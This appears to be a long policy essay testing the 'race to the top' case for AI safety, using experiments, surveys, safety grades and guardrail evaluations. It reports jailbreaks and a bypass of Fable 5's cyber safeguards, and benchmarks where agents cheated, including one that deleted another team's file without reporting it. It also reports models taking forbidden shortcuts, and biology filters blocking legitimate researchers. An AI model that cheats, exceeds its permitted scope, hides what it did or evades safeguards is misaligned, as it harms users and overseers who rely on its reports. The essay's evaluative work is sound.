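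Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data: that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a player's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, who chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The rate was 64% in a 10% group that the researchers added later. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this difference.) Making the gamble much riskier for the player therefore changed behaviour only a little.

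They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was in how players responded to the rival's last move. In their fullest analysis, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of about 0.61). A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one.

The same result means that players were more likely to play Safe after a rival played Safe than after a rival played Unsafe, and Amodei's argument needs some response of that kind. But the response looks too small to make caution profitable by itself. In the two-company game, being Careful is the more profitable choice if it raises the chance of a Careful rival by more than 43 percentage points. Multiplying the odds by 1.8 changes a probability by at most about 15 points. The estimated effect was larger for players who had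 just chosen Unsafe themselves, but still at most about 25 points. The comparison is loose because the games differ and one Safe reply can lead to another in a repeated race.

Even the 15-point figure is uncertain. The researchers warn against reading the coefficient as cause and effect, because each move depends on everything both players have done before. In the type of analysis they preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Part of the larger figure may come from pairs that chose Unsafe more often throughout. But a pair's baseline also absorbs some real influence, because the two players shape each other's habits.

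The evidence that falling behind led people to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again.

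Companies are also in a different situation from these players in ways that matter for the race to the top. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and the public. Players saw all their rival's moves, while a company rarely knows how long a competitor spent on testing. The game also had no customers, recruits or investors, so it tests whether people follow an example when nobody else rewards them for it.

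### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, humans 56%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were more cautious than humans, at 22% and 33%.

The AI models also reacted to different things. In a statistical model that Pham and colleagues built to predict human choices, the rival's previous move carried 48% of the weight. That move mattered about as much for Claude Sonnet 5, but the gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk mattered most for two Gemini models. The human result is a reanalysis of data from the original players, not a replication.

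A low Unsafe rate may be weak evidence of how a model would weigh a real trade-off. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. Such a model could be choosing "Safe" because of the word itself rather than the move's effect on the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han's simple evolutionary model of the game, in which strategies that earn more become more common, predicted people's behaviour no better. At its main setting, it predicts 98% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60% and 2% at 90%, where real people stayed at 56%. Its predictions came closer once they added a lot of random behaviour. Neither language models nor ideal strategists seem to be good substitutes for human decision-makers in this race, and nobody has run the experiment with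 people who manage AI companies.

### Staff

Amodei's account of recruitment is the main evidence that safety practices help a company attract and keep staff. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, but gives no figures for how many came because of its safety practices, how many chose a rival instead, or how many later left.

Amodei also hears mostly from people who accepted jobs at Anthropic. Researchers who object to building frontier models at all are unlikely to apply, and those who preferred a rival's pay or computing power have no reason to tell him so. And because Amodei asks recruits to tell other companies which practice persuaded them to join, those companies hear a message that Anthropic encouraged. They may still act on it, but their interest is a poor measure of how many people chose a job because of that practice.

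A choice experiment would be a better test. Researchers could show AI engineers pairs of job offers that differed in pay, computing power and safety practices, and estimate how much salary the engineers would give up to work for a more careful employer.

### What customers pay for

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. The survey included an experiment in which each user chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans. The plans differed in price, whether people at the company could read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou used the choices to calculate how much each protection was worth to users.

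| Feature | Value per month | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Price | – | 38% |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. So some customers would move to a company that protected them better, and *m*, the shift in sales in the two-company game, can be above zero. But the plans were hypothetical, and the same people's habits suggest less enthusiasm. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, yet about 60% did not know whether their assistant was trained on them, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

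Zou's plans did not differ in how well the company guarded against bioweapons or cyberattacks, but her results on trust bear on that indirectly. Among users who ranked both assistants in a pair for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT and 66% put it above Gemini. But only 41% of people who had heard of Claude and didn't use it placed it in their top three, compared with 76% of its users. ChatGPT and Gemini did better among their own non-users, at 54% and 60%.

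If Anthropic's reputation for caution were drawing in the public, non-users would probably trust Claude more than they do. Zou thinks people come to trust it by using it, although her survey can't rule out that trusting people choose it in the first place. Either way, people can learn from using an assistant whether it is helpful and accurate, but they learn almost nothing about whether it would help someone else make a pathogen.

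General trust in AI may not favour a careful company either. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Greater trust in AI was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee, but had no clear link to the amount. The survey measured trust in AI as a whole. If one company's good conduct raises that trust, it also enlarges the market for its rivals, including any that spent nothing on safety.

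Business customers have similar worries and more money at stake. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports the analyst firm's survey of 820 decision-makers from the first half of 2026. In it, 55% named reliability and false answers as a top difficulty in adopting generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security. These are obstacles to using AI at all, so they don't show why a business chose one model over another. They are consistent with theoretical models in which businesses pay for safety that lowers their own costs.

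### The Pentagon refusal

The best-known case of customers responding to a company's principles came in February 2026, when Anthropic declined to work with the US Department of War on the department's terms and OpenAI made a deal with it. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports the response using data from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. On February 28, American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the day before. Claude's American downloads grew 37% on February 27 and another 51% the next day, and on March 2 they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions also rose, by 28% on February 27 and 25% on February 28.

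Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's American app store on January 28 and, judging from Lee's figures, had already climbed roughly 100 places by February 22. Claude had also recently added a feature for importing a user's history from other assistants. Downloads of Gemini, whose maker was not involved in the dispute, rose 9% on one of the days, a little faster than usual. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

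The evidence from the following months is harder to interpret. *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the assistant market had fallen to 46.4% by May 31. But *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) notes that people were also increasingly choosing Gemini, which had taken no stand. ChatGPT also kept growing and had reached a billion monthly app users by June, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*.

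Claude's growth lasted. *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites estimates by the data firm AppMagic that Claude's mobile revenue rose from $7.5 million in January to $97.2 million in July. ChatGPT's was $312.2 million. The estimates exclude web subscriptions and business contracts, and they don't show which customers admired the refusal and which wanted a better coding assistant.

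The refusal was also not the kind of safeguard that the race to the top mainly concerns. According to Tech Digest, Anthropic objected to surveillance and autonomous weapons. Users rewarded the company for standing up to the government over a use of AI that they could easily picture.

### Safety for people who are not customers

Biology safeguards are a harder test of the customer channel. In October 2026, Amodei answered a critic by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was the company's biological safeguards, which Amodei described as strict enough that biologists joke about them. He added that rivals sometimes use this strictness to sell against Anthropic.

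Here *m* is negative for some customers. A biologist whose legitimate question is blocked gets no answer, though the safeguard benefits everyone who might have caught an engineered disease. A rival with looser safeguards gains the sale. Amodei was defending his company's record, so he had a reason to stress its sacrifices, and he gave no figure for the lost business. Still, his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market rewards safety in general, and in his later essay he claims only that customers "sometimes" respond as recruits do.

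Even a customer who cared about outsiders might not be able to tell a strong safeguard from a weak one, whereas false answers and leaked data are eventually discovered. Some precautions protect both customers and outsiders. An agent that stays within its instructions is more useful to a business and less dangerous to others, so competition for customers could improve that kind of safety even if no one cared about outsiders.

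*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats AI companies' neglect of catastrophic risk as a market failure. It proposes mandatory insurance, with insurers requiring every company to take minimum precautions. Every developer, including those less careful than their rivals, would then pay for part of the risk it imposes on outsiders.

### Investors

Investors have funded a company that talks about catastrophe. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, when it published its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology.

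That shows investors will tolerate a safety-minded company, at least a fast-growing one, but not that they reward it for caution. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, and makes clear that it won't slow the pace of development alone. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little there about the risks to everyone else.

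The filing emphasizes investors' losses, although Anthropic had good reason to advertise its restraint there if it expected investors to pay extra for it. This emphasis is normal and is weak evidence of what investors want, because lawyers write such filings largely to protect a company from later lawsuits. Share price changes when Anthropic delays or restricts a model would be better evidence, provided that the announcement didn't come with other news.

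## How far other companies copied the safety practices

The most direct evidence for the race to the top is that many other AI companies adopted safety practices similar to Anthropic's after Anthropic did, at least on paper. It is harder to tell whether they did so because of Anthropic's example, and whether the practices changed how they build and release models.

### Safety frameworks

According to GovAI, Anthropic's RSP of September 2023 was the first frontier safety framework. OpenAI published its own that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic describes both as following "within a few months", though Google took eight. Meta published its framework after 17 months. Legislators and regulators then turned the practice into rules. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all call on frontier developers to write and publish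 frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the RSP |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes a framework; 16 companies promise frameworks at a summit in Seoul |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework; the Seoul promises fall due |
| July 2025 | The EU's code of practice appears |
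| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act |

Voluntary adoption seems to have stalled before every company had a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, including Anthropic, and GovAI also counted twelve in early 2026. METR also records that four more companies joined the sixteen that made the promise at Seoul, so at least eight of the twenty had published no framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, found no framework at four of them: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, and two Seoul signatories, Mistral and Z.ai.

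### Example, promises and expected laws

OpenAI's framework is the best evidence that companies followed Anthropic's example. OpenAI competes most directly with Anthropic for researchers, and it published its framework three months after Anthropic's RSP and five months before the Seoul summit. GovAI also says that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. But a company that copied Anthropic's design may have decided to publish a framework for other reasons.

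A promise to governments better explains when later adopters published their frameworks. The companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish them by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published days before the Seoul meeting, and Meta published the month of the deadline. The twelve companies in METR's count also include Naver, a South Korean internet company, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Neither obviously competes with Anthropic for the San Francisco researchers in Amodei's account of recruitment.

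METR did much to spread the practice. Its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template, with placeholders to fill in, for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. It starts with cheap preliminary tests. A small developer could adopt it without any interest in what Anthropic did.

Expected regulation probably mattered too, especially for the later revisions, since a company that will soon be legally required to publish a framework loses little by publishing it early. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

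These explanations overlap, because at Seoul governments asked companies to do what Anthropic and OpenAI had already done. Anthropic's example may therefore have influenced rivals more through officials than through the market. That would still fit the argument's fifth premise, which counts lawmakers among those who take up a careful company's practices, but it is weaker support for the idea that job candidates, customers and the press pushed rivals to adopt them. Records of the meetings where Google and Meta approved their frameworks would be better evidence of their reasons than the dates are.

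Anthropic also hoped that when a model crossed one of the RSP's danger thresholds, the evidence would persuade other developers and governments to act. By its own account, this largely failed. Anthropic says the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic switched on its safeguards as a precaution, and concedes that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same.

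### Classifiers and risk reports

Publishing a framework costs little compared with running a safeguard on every request. Anthropic says the RSP led it to develop the biological and chemical classifiers that it switched on in May 2025, and that "some companies" have since adopted similar ones for biological weapons. It doesn't name the companies or say when they adopted them.

OpenAI now runs such classifiers. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes an outside test of an OpenAI model with and without them. SecureBio got access on October 26, three weeks before the model's release. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused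 throughout.

This is good evidence that OpenAI takes the same danger seriously and changes a model when outsiders find a fault. But OpenAI lists biological weapons in its own framework, which gives it a reason to build classifiers regardless of what Anthropic does, so this isn't evidence that it got the idea from Anthropic.

Not every large developer has reached the same standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compared the safeguards of four leading models in July 2026. The safeguards on the Anthropic and OpenAI models held, while those on the Google and xAI models were cheap to break.

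Risk reports are a newer practice. In its February 2026 RSP, Anthropic promised to publish, every three to six months, an assessment of the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff use. The reports must also give the company's reasons for going ahead. GovAI wrote soon afterwards that no other frontier company explained such decisions in a structured way. But it also found that the information resembles what SB 53 and the EU code already call for. If rivals start publishing similar reports, the law will explain the change at least as well as Anthropic's example does.

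### Practices that did not spread, or spread the other way

An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index credited Anthropic with the only trials of biological risk that used human participants. These uplift trials measure how much a model improves people's ability to do something dangerous. In the 2026 edition, no company, including Anthropic, had run one on the flagship model under review, and one reviewer called the gap "a big threat vector". So rivals did not copy one of the most informative tests. Uplift trials are slow and expensive, and outsiders seldom notice when a company skips one. Anthropic's trouble with its laboratory study suggests another reason companies skip them: the results may arrive too late to affect a release.

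Other companies have also influenced Anthropic. In the earlier edition, OpenAI was the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy, which sets out how staff can report dangers and how they are protected if they do. By 2026, Anthropic had published one too, and Google DeepMind and Meta had given the Institute details or published related rules. OpenAI also overtook Anthropic in the Index's grading of risk assessment, because it tested for more dangers and used a wider range of outside testers.

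One would expect this if companies compete on safety generally, and Amodei has said that Anthropic did not always lead. But it weakens the case that Anthropic in particular is needed, because if OpenAI sometimes sets the example, some of these practices might have spread without Anthropic. Anthropic has since promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. GovAI welcomed the promise as support for a race to the top and encouraged other companies to copy it.

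### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

The companies' frameworks rely heavily on each company checking its own work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no developer had a truly independent review of its safety tests. They wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of the outsiders who tested their models. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of one model finished only after its own staff had used the model widely for a period, which is late for a model that could do harm inside the company.

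Outside access was growing by then. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of a pilot assessment by METR, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. The pilot ran in February and March 2026 and examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission. METR brought in the four competitors at once, so none had to lose time by going first.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that Gan analysed, followed that month. In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

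An auditor who visits to check a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works there. But the Accord covers SpaceX, whose AI developer xAI had done little to follow the leaders on safety. If xAI now hires a competent auditor, it will be largely because of pressure from the White House. Anthropic made its own commitment in the same month as the Accord, so it will be hard to tell how much its example influenced any later hiring by its rivals.

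### Grades for nine companies

Judging whether companies that adopt safety practices on paper also behave more safely requires evidence from outside those companies. The Future of Life Institute's Index provides some. Its July 2026 edition covers 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of very advanced AI), governance, and information sharing. Institute staff gathered public documents, test results and news reports up to June 3, and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, using fixed standards but weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas.

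| Company | Previous grade (December 2025) | Grade (July 2026) | Score out of 4.3 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
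| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic again received the highest grade, a C+, which was also the best grade in the earlier edition. Between December and July, only Meta's grade rose, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. If Anthropic's example were raising standards across the industry, the lowest-graded companies should be improving.

Some of the fall may come from changes in the Index. The institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use, the panel gained a member, and for the first time xAI did not answer the survey. Seven months is also a short period. Still, there is no sign in the grades that the lagging companies are catching up.

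The Index also partly measures what companies publish about safety. The institute cannot check the companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are true. A company that published a great deal but didn't follow it in practice might score fairly well, while a secretive one with good internal controls would score badly. The overall grade also combines preparation for catastrophes with issues such as privacy and watermarks.

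The reviewers' comments on individual frameworks give more evidence of whether companies' practices match their written policies. xAI has published danger thresholds but has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, and the reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". OpenAI's leadership can overrule its own safety advisory group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind, apart from top executives, could stop a release. Meta scored reasonably well on the quality of its whistleblowing policy but enforced an agreement that barred criticism of the company.

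Companies can also copy a rival's decision to weaken its safety practices. One reviewer thought Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the panel's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened such promises.

### How often AI agents cheat

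In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that avoids some of the Index's problems. The tracker rates models on what they do in tests, and Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

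| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Models with downloadable weights from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

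Customers have good reason to reward developers whose models don't cheat, yet the worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Google's models alone cheated at rates from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer's general approach to safety doesn't reliably carry over to all its models. OpenAI's best model cheated less often than Anthropic's best, although Anthropic has the stronger reputation for caution.

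The same two developers can be much closer on a different danger. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against help with biological weapons, a single attack succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. That difference is twofold, compared with tenfold for cheating. If customers drive safety, it is a little surprising that the gap is wider for cheating, since they lose more from it.

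One set of results can't show that any company copied another's safety practices. Gray Swan tests new models as they come out, so in about a year its results should show whether the developers with the worst scores have caught up.

A low score also doesn't mean that a model rarely cheats elsewhere. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic all took forbidden shortcuts in cybersecurity tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, the models called this wrong less than half the time. The institute counted any action outside the permitted scope as cheating and had not prompted the models to cheat. It treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

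### The least careful developer

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks that supporters of the race to the top are relying on the wrong kind of pressure. He accepted in *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025 that competition gets some problems fixed. When a model becomes unreliable, customers complain, the developer hurries to repair it, and rivals with the same fault have to keep up. But he argues that pressure to be safer does not guarantee that every developer will act safely, and his main example is Meta's 17-month delay. He thinks there must also be minimum safety practices for all developers, which he calls lifting up the floor.

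Some invented numbers show why the least careful company's practices matter. Suppose four careful companies each carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless fifth carries 6%, for a total of roughly 10%. If the four careful companies learn from one another and halve their risk, the average reduction across the five companies is 40%, but the total falls only to about 8%, a reduction of a fifth. The example set by a careful company could then offset a rise in risk of at most 25%, by the break-even rule for its effect on total risk. If only the careless company halved its risk, the total would fall further, to about 7%.

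A company with weak safeguards may add little danger if its models are also weak. DeepSeek, for instance, had no model in the top ten when the Future of Life Institute chose companies for its Index. This reasoning applies less to xAI, which is closer to the frontier, and it stops applying to any company that catches up.

Anthropic's supporters can reply that voluntary practice makes a legal minimum possible. Lawmakers are reluctant to require something that companies call unworkable. That objection is much weaker once one developer has written a framework or run a classifier at reasonable cost. Companies that already comply also have less reason to fight the law, and may even welcome a rule that makes their rivals pay the same costs. Anthropic says it hoped from the start that policies like the RSP would become industry standards or inform laws. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* applies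 the same reasoning to safeguards, proposing a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use.

The laws on frameworks are good evidence for this reply. The practice went from one company to legal requirements in about two years, and GovAI considers the companies' frameworks a foundation for the rules. Nobody can say whether California, New York and the EU would have achieved as much without them. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, points to a different model in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. He argues that New York had already dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity through minimum standards and transparency rules, and that AI companies had broken their voluntary commitments and undercut one another on safety to release sooner. By his account, the law was needed because voluntary practice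 had failed, though he could still have used the companies' frameworks when deciding what to require.

The legal minimum is also low so far. Publishing a framework is easier than having strong safeguards, and a developer could meet a duty to publish one with a document as loose as xAI's. The EU has gone further than most governments in regulating AI, yet Mistral, the EU's leading developer, came last in the Future of Life Institute's Index.

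Anthropic admits that government action has been slow and that safety has made little progress in Washington. GovAI replies that if Anthropic thinks only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for strong rules. The more the race to the top depends on lawmakers to regulate the least careful companies, the more Anthropic's lobbying matters, and a company does not need a frontier model to lobby.

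## Tests of the guardrails on released models

A careful company's example does little good if the models it sells do serious harm, so the race-to-the-top argument depends on guardrails preventing most of that harm. How much misuse a release adds depends on how many people seriously try to misuse the model, how often they get past the guardrails, and how much more the model helps them than anything else they could use. Most published tests measure only how often attackers get past the guardrails.

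### How the layers work

Developers first train the model to refuse dangerous requests by giving it many examples and rewarding it for declining. This adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, but it gives weak protection against people who try to get around it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, purpose-built attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a Claude model that had no other protection.

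Classifiers add a check from outside the model. Anthropic writes rules about what Claude may help with, generates artificial conversations from those rules, and trains the classifier, a smaller AI system, on the conversations. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected organisations with fewer safeguards. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system tells the user and sends the request to an older, weaker Claude model, which may still answer it.

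Some customers can get access without these blocks. Anthropic said in a May 2025 report that it manually reviews these customers' legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. The company also reviews past account activity for patterns of misuse, bans offenders, and pays outsiders who report weaknesses.

### Attacks on the biological classifiers

The first version of Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of those purpose-built attacks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

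A 4.4% success rate may understate the risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had a 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closed the account after five attempts, the chance would be 20%. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is why a developer needs to monitor accounts even if it has a good classifier.

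In 2025 Anthropic also invited the public to break its classifiers in an eight-level challenge. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to give a wide range of forbidden answers. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because someone making a weapon needs help with many different steps.

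Government testers also found serious weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), working with the company, found another universal jailbreak, among other faults, and that Anthropic changed its safeguards in response. This is a good reason to let outsiders test guardrails and not rely on a developer's own tests.

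Later versions of the classifiers need less computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs. The best one screens every exchange with a very lightweight check on the model's internal signals, backed by a second, more thorough stage. It was the hardest of the four to break and used the least computing power.

These results apply only where the classifiers are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers did not cover chats with contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Nobody needed to defeat the classifiers in those chats. A public challenge wouldn't have found the gap, but an auditor who compared the company's traffic with its classifier records could have.

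### The dispute over Fable 5

The most public test of Anthropic's guardrails concerned cybersecurity. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon presented its findings to officials as a national security threat.

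Anthropic disagreed about how much the bypass mattered. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Amazon's technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. All eight weaker models that Anthropic tried, including two from OpenAI and one from China, could write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, Amazon gained very little by getting past the safeguard.

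Anthropic had planned for small failures of this kind. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. For Fable 5 it made this "safety margin" larger than for any earlier model. After Amazon's report it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, though this is the company's own account, published as it put the model back on sale.

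The safeguards work mainly by withholding the model's newest abilities. Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 performs about as well on cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over blocked requests. This keeps the added danger low but also denies the public the benefits of the newer model's cybersecurity abilities.

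The dispute also led Anthropic to propose a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic scores a jailbreak partly by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

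Scoring a jailbreak by the risk it adds beyond what rivals' models already pose is a sensible way to decide which faults to fix first. But it also means that a company's jailbreaks get lower severity scores whenever rivals release more dangerous models. A low score shows that the company added little risk, though the total risk may still be rising.

### What legitimate users lose

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a guardrail that blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier. The broad guardrail let Anthropic release the model sooner but made it less useful, mainly to biologists.

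In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Patients asking about lab results and doctors asking about treatment benefited most. Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research or drug development.

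A guardrail that affects well under 1% of all conversations can still block most of a virologist's work. False alarms will also outnumber real ones when real danger is rare. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous (an invented figure), a classifier that catches 95% of dangerous conversations and wrongly stops 0.38% of the rest would stop nine or ten dangerous conversations in a million, along with about 3,800 harmless ones. That is about 400 harmless conversations stopped for each dangerous one, which may be acceptable if the danger is a pandemic but would be hard to justify for lesser harms.

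Vetted access reduces the loss for some scientists. Anthropic has a verification programme for life science professionals. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers, and offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have a contract with OpenAI. Scientists at small or unaffiliated laboratories are less likely to qualify.

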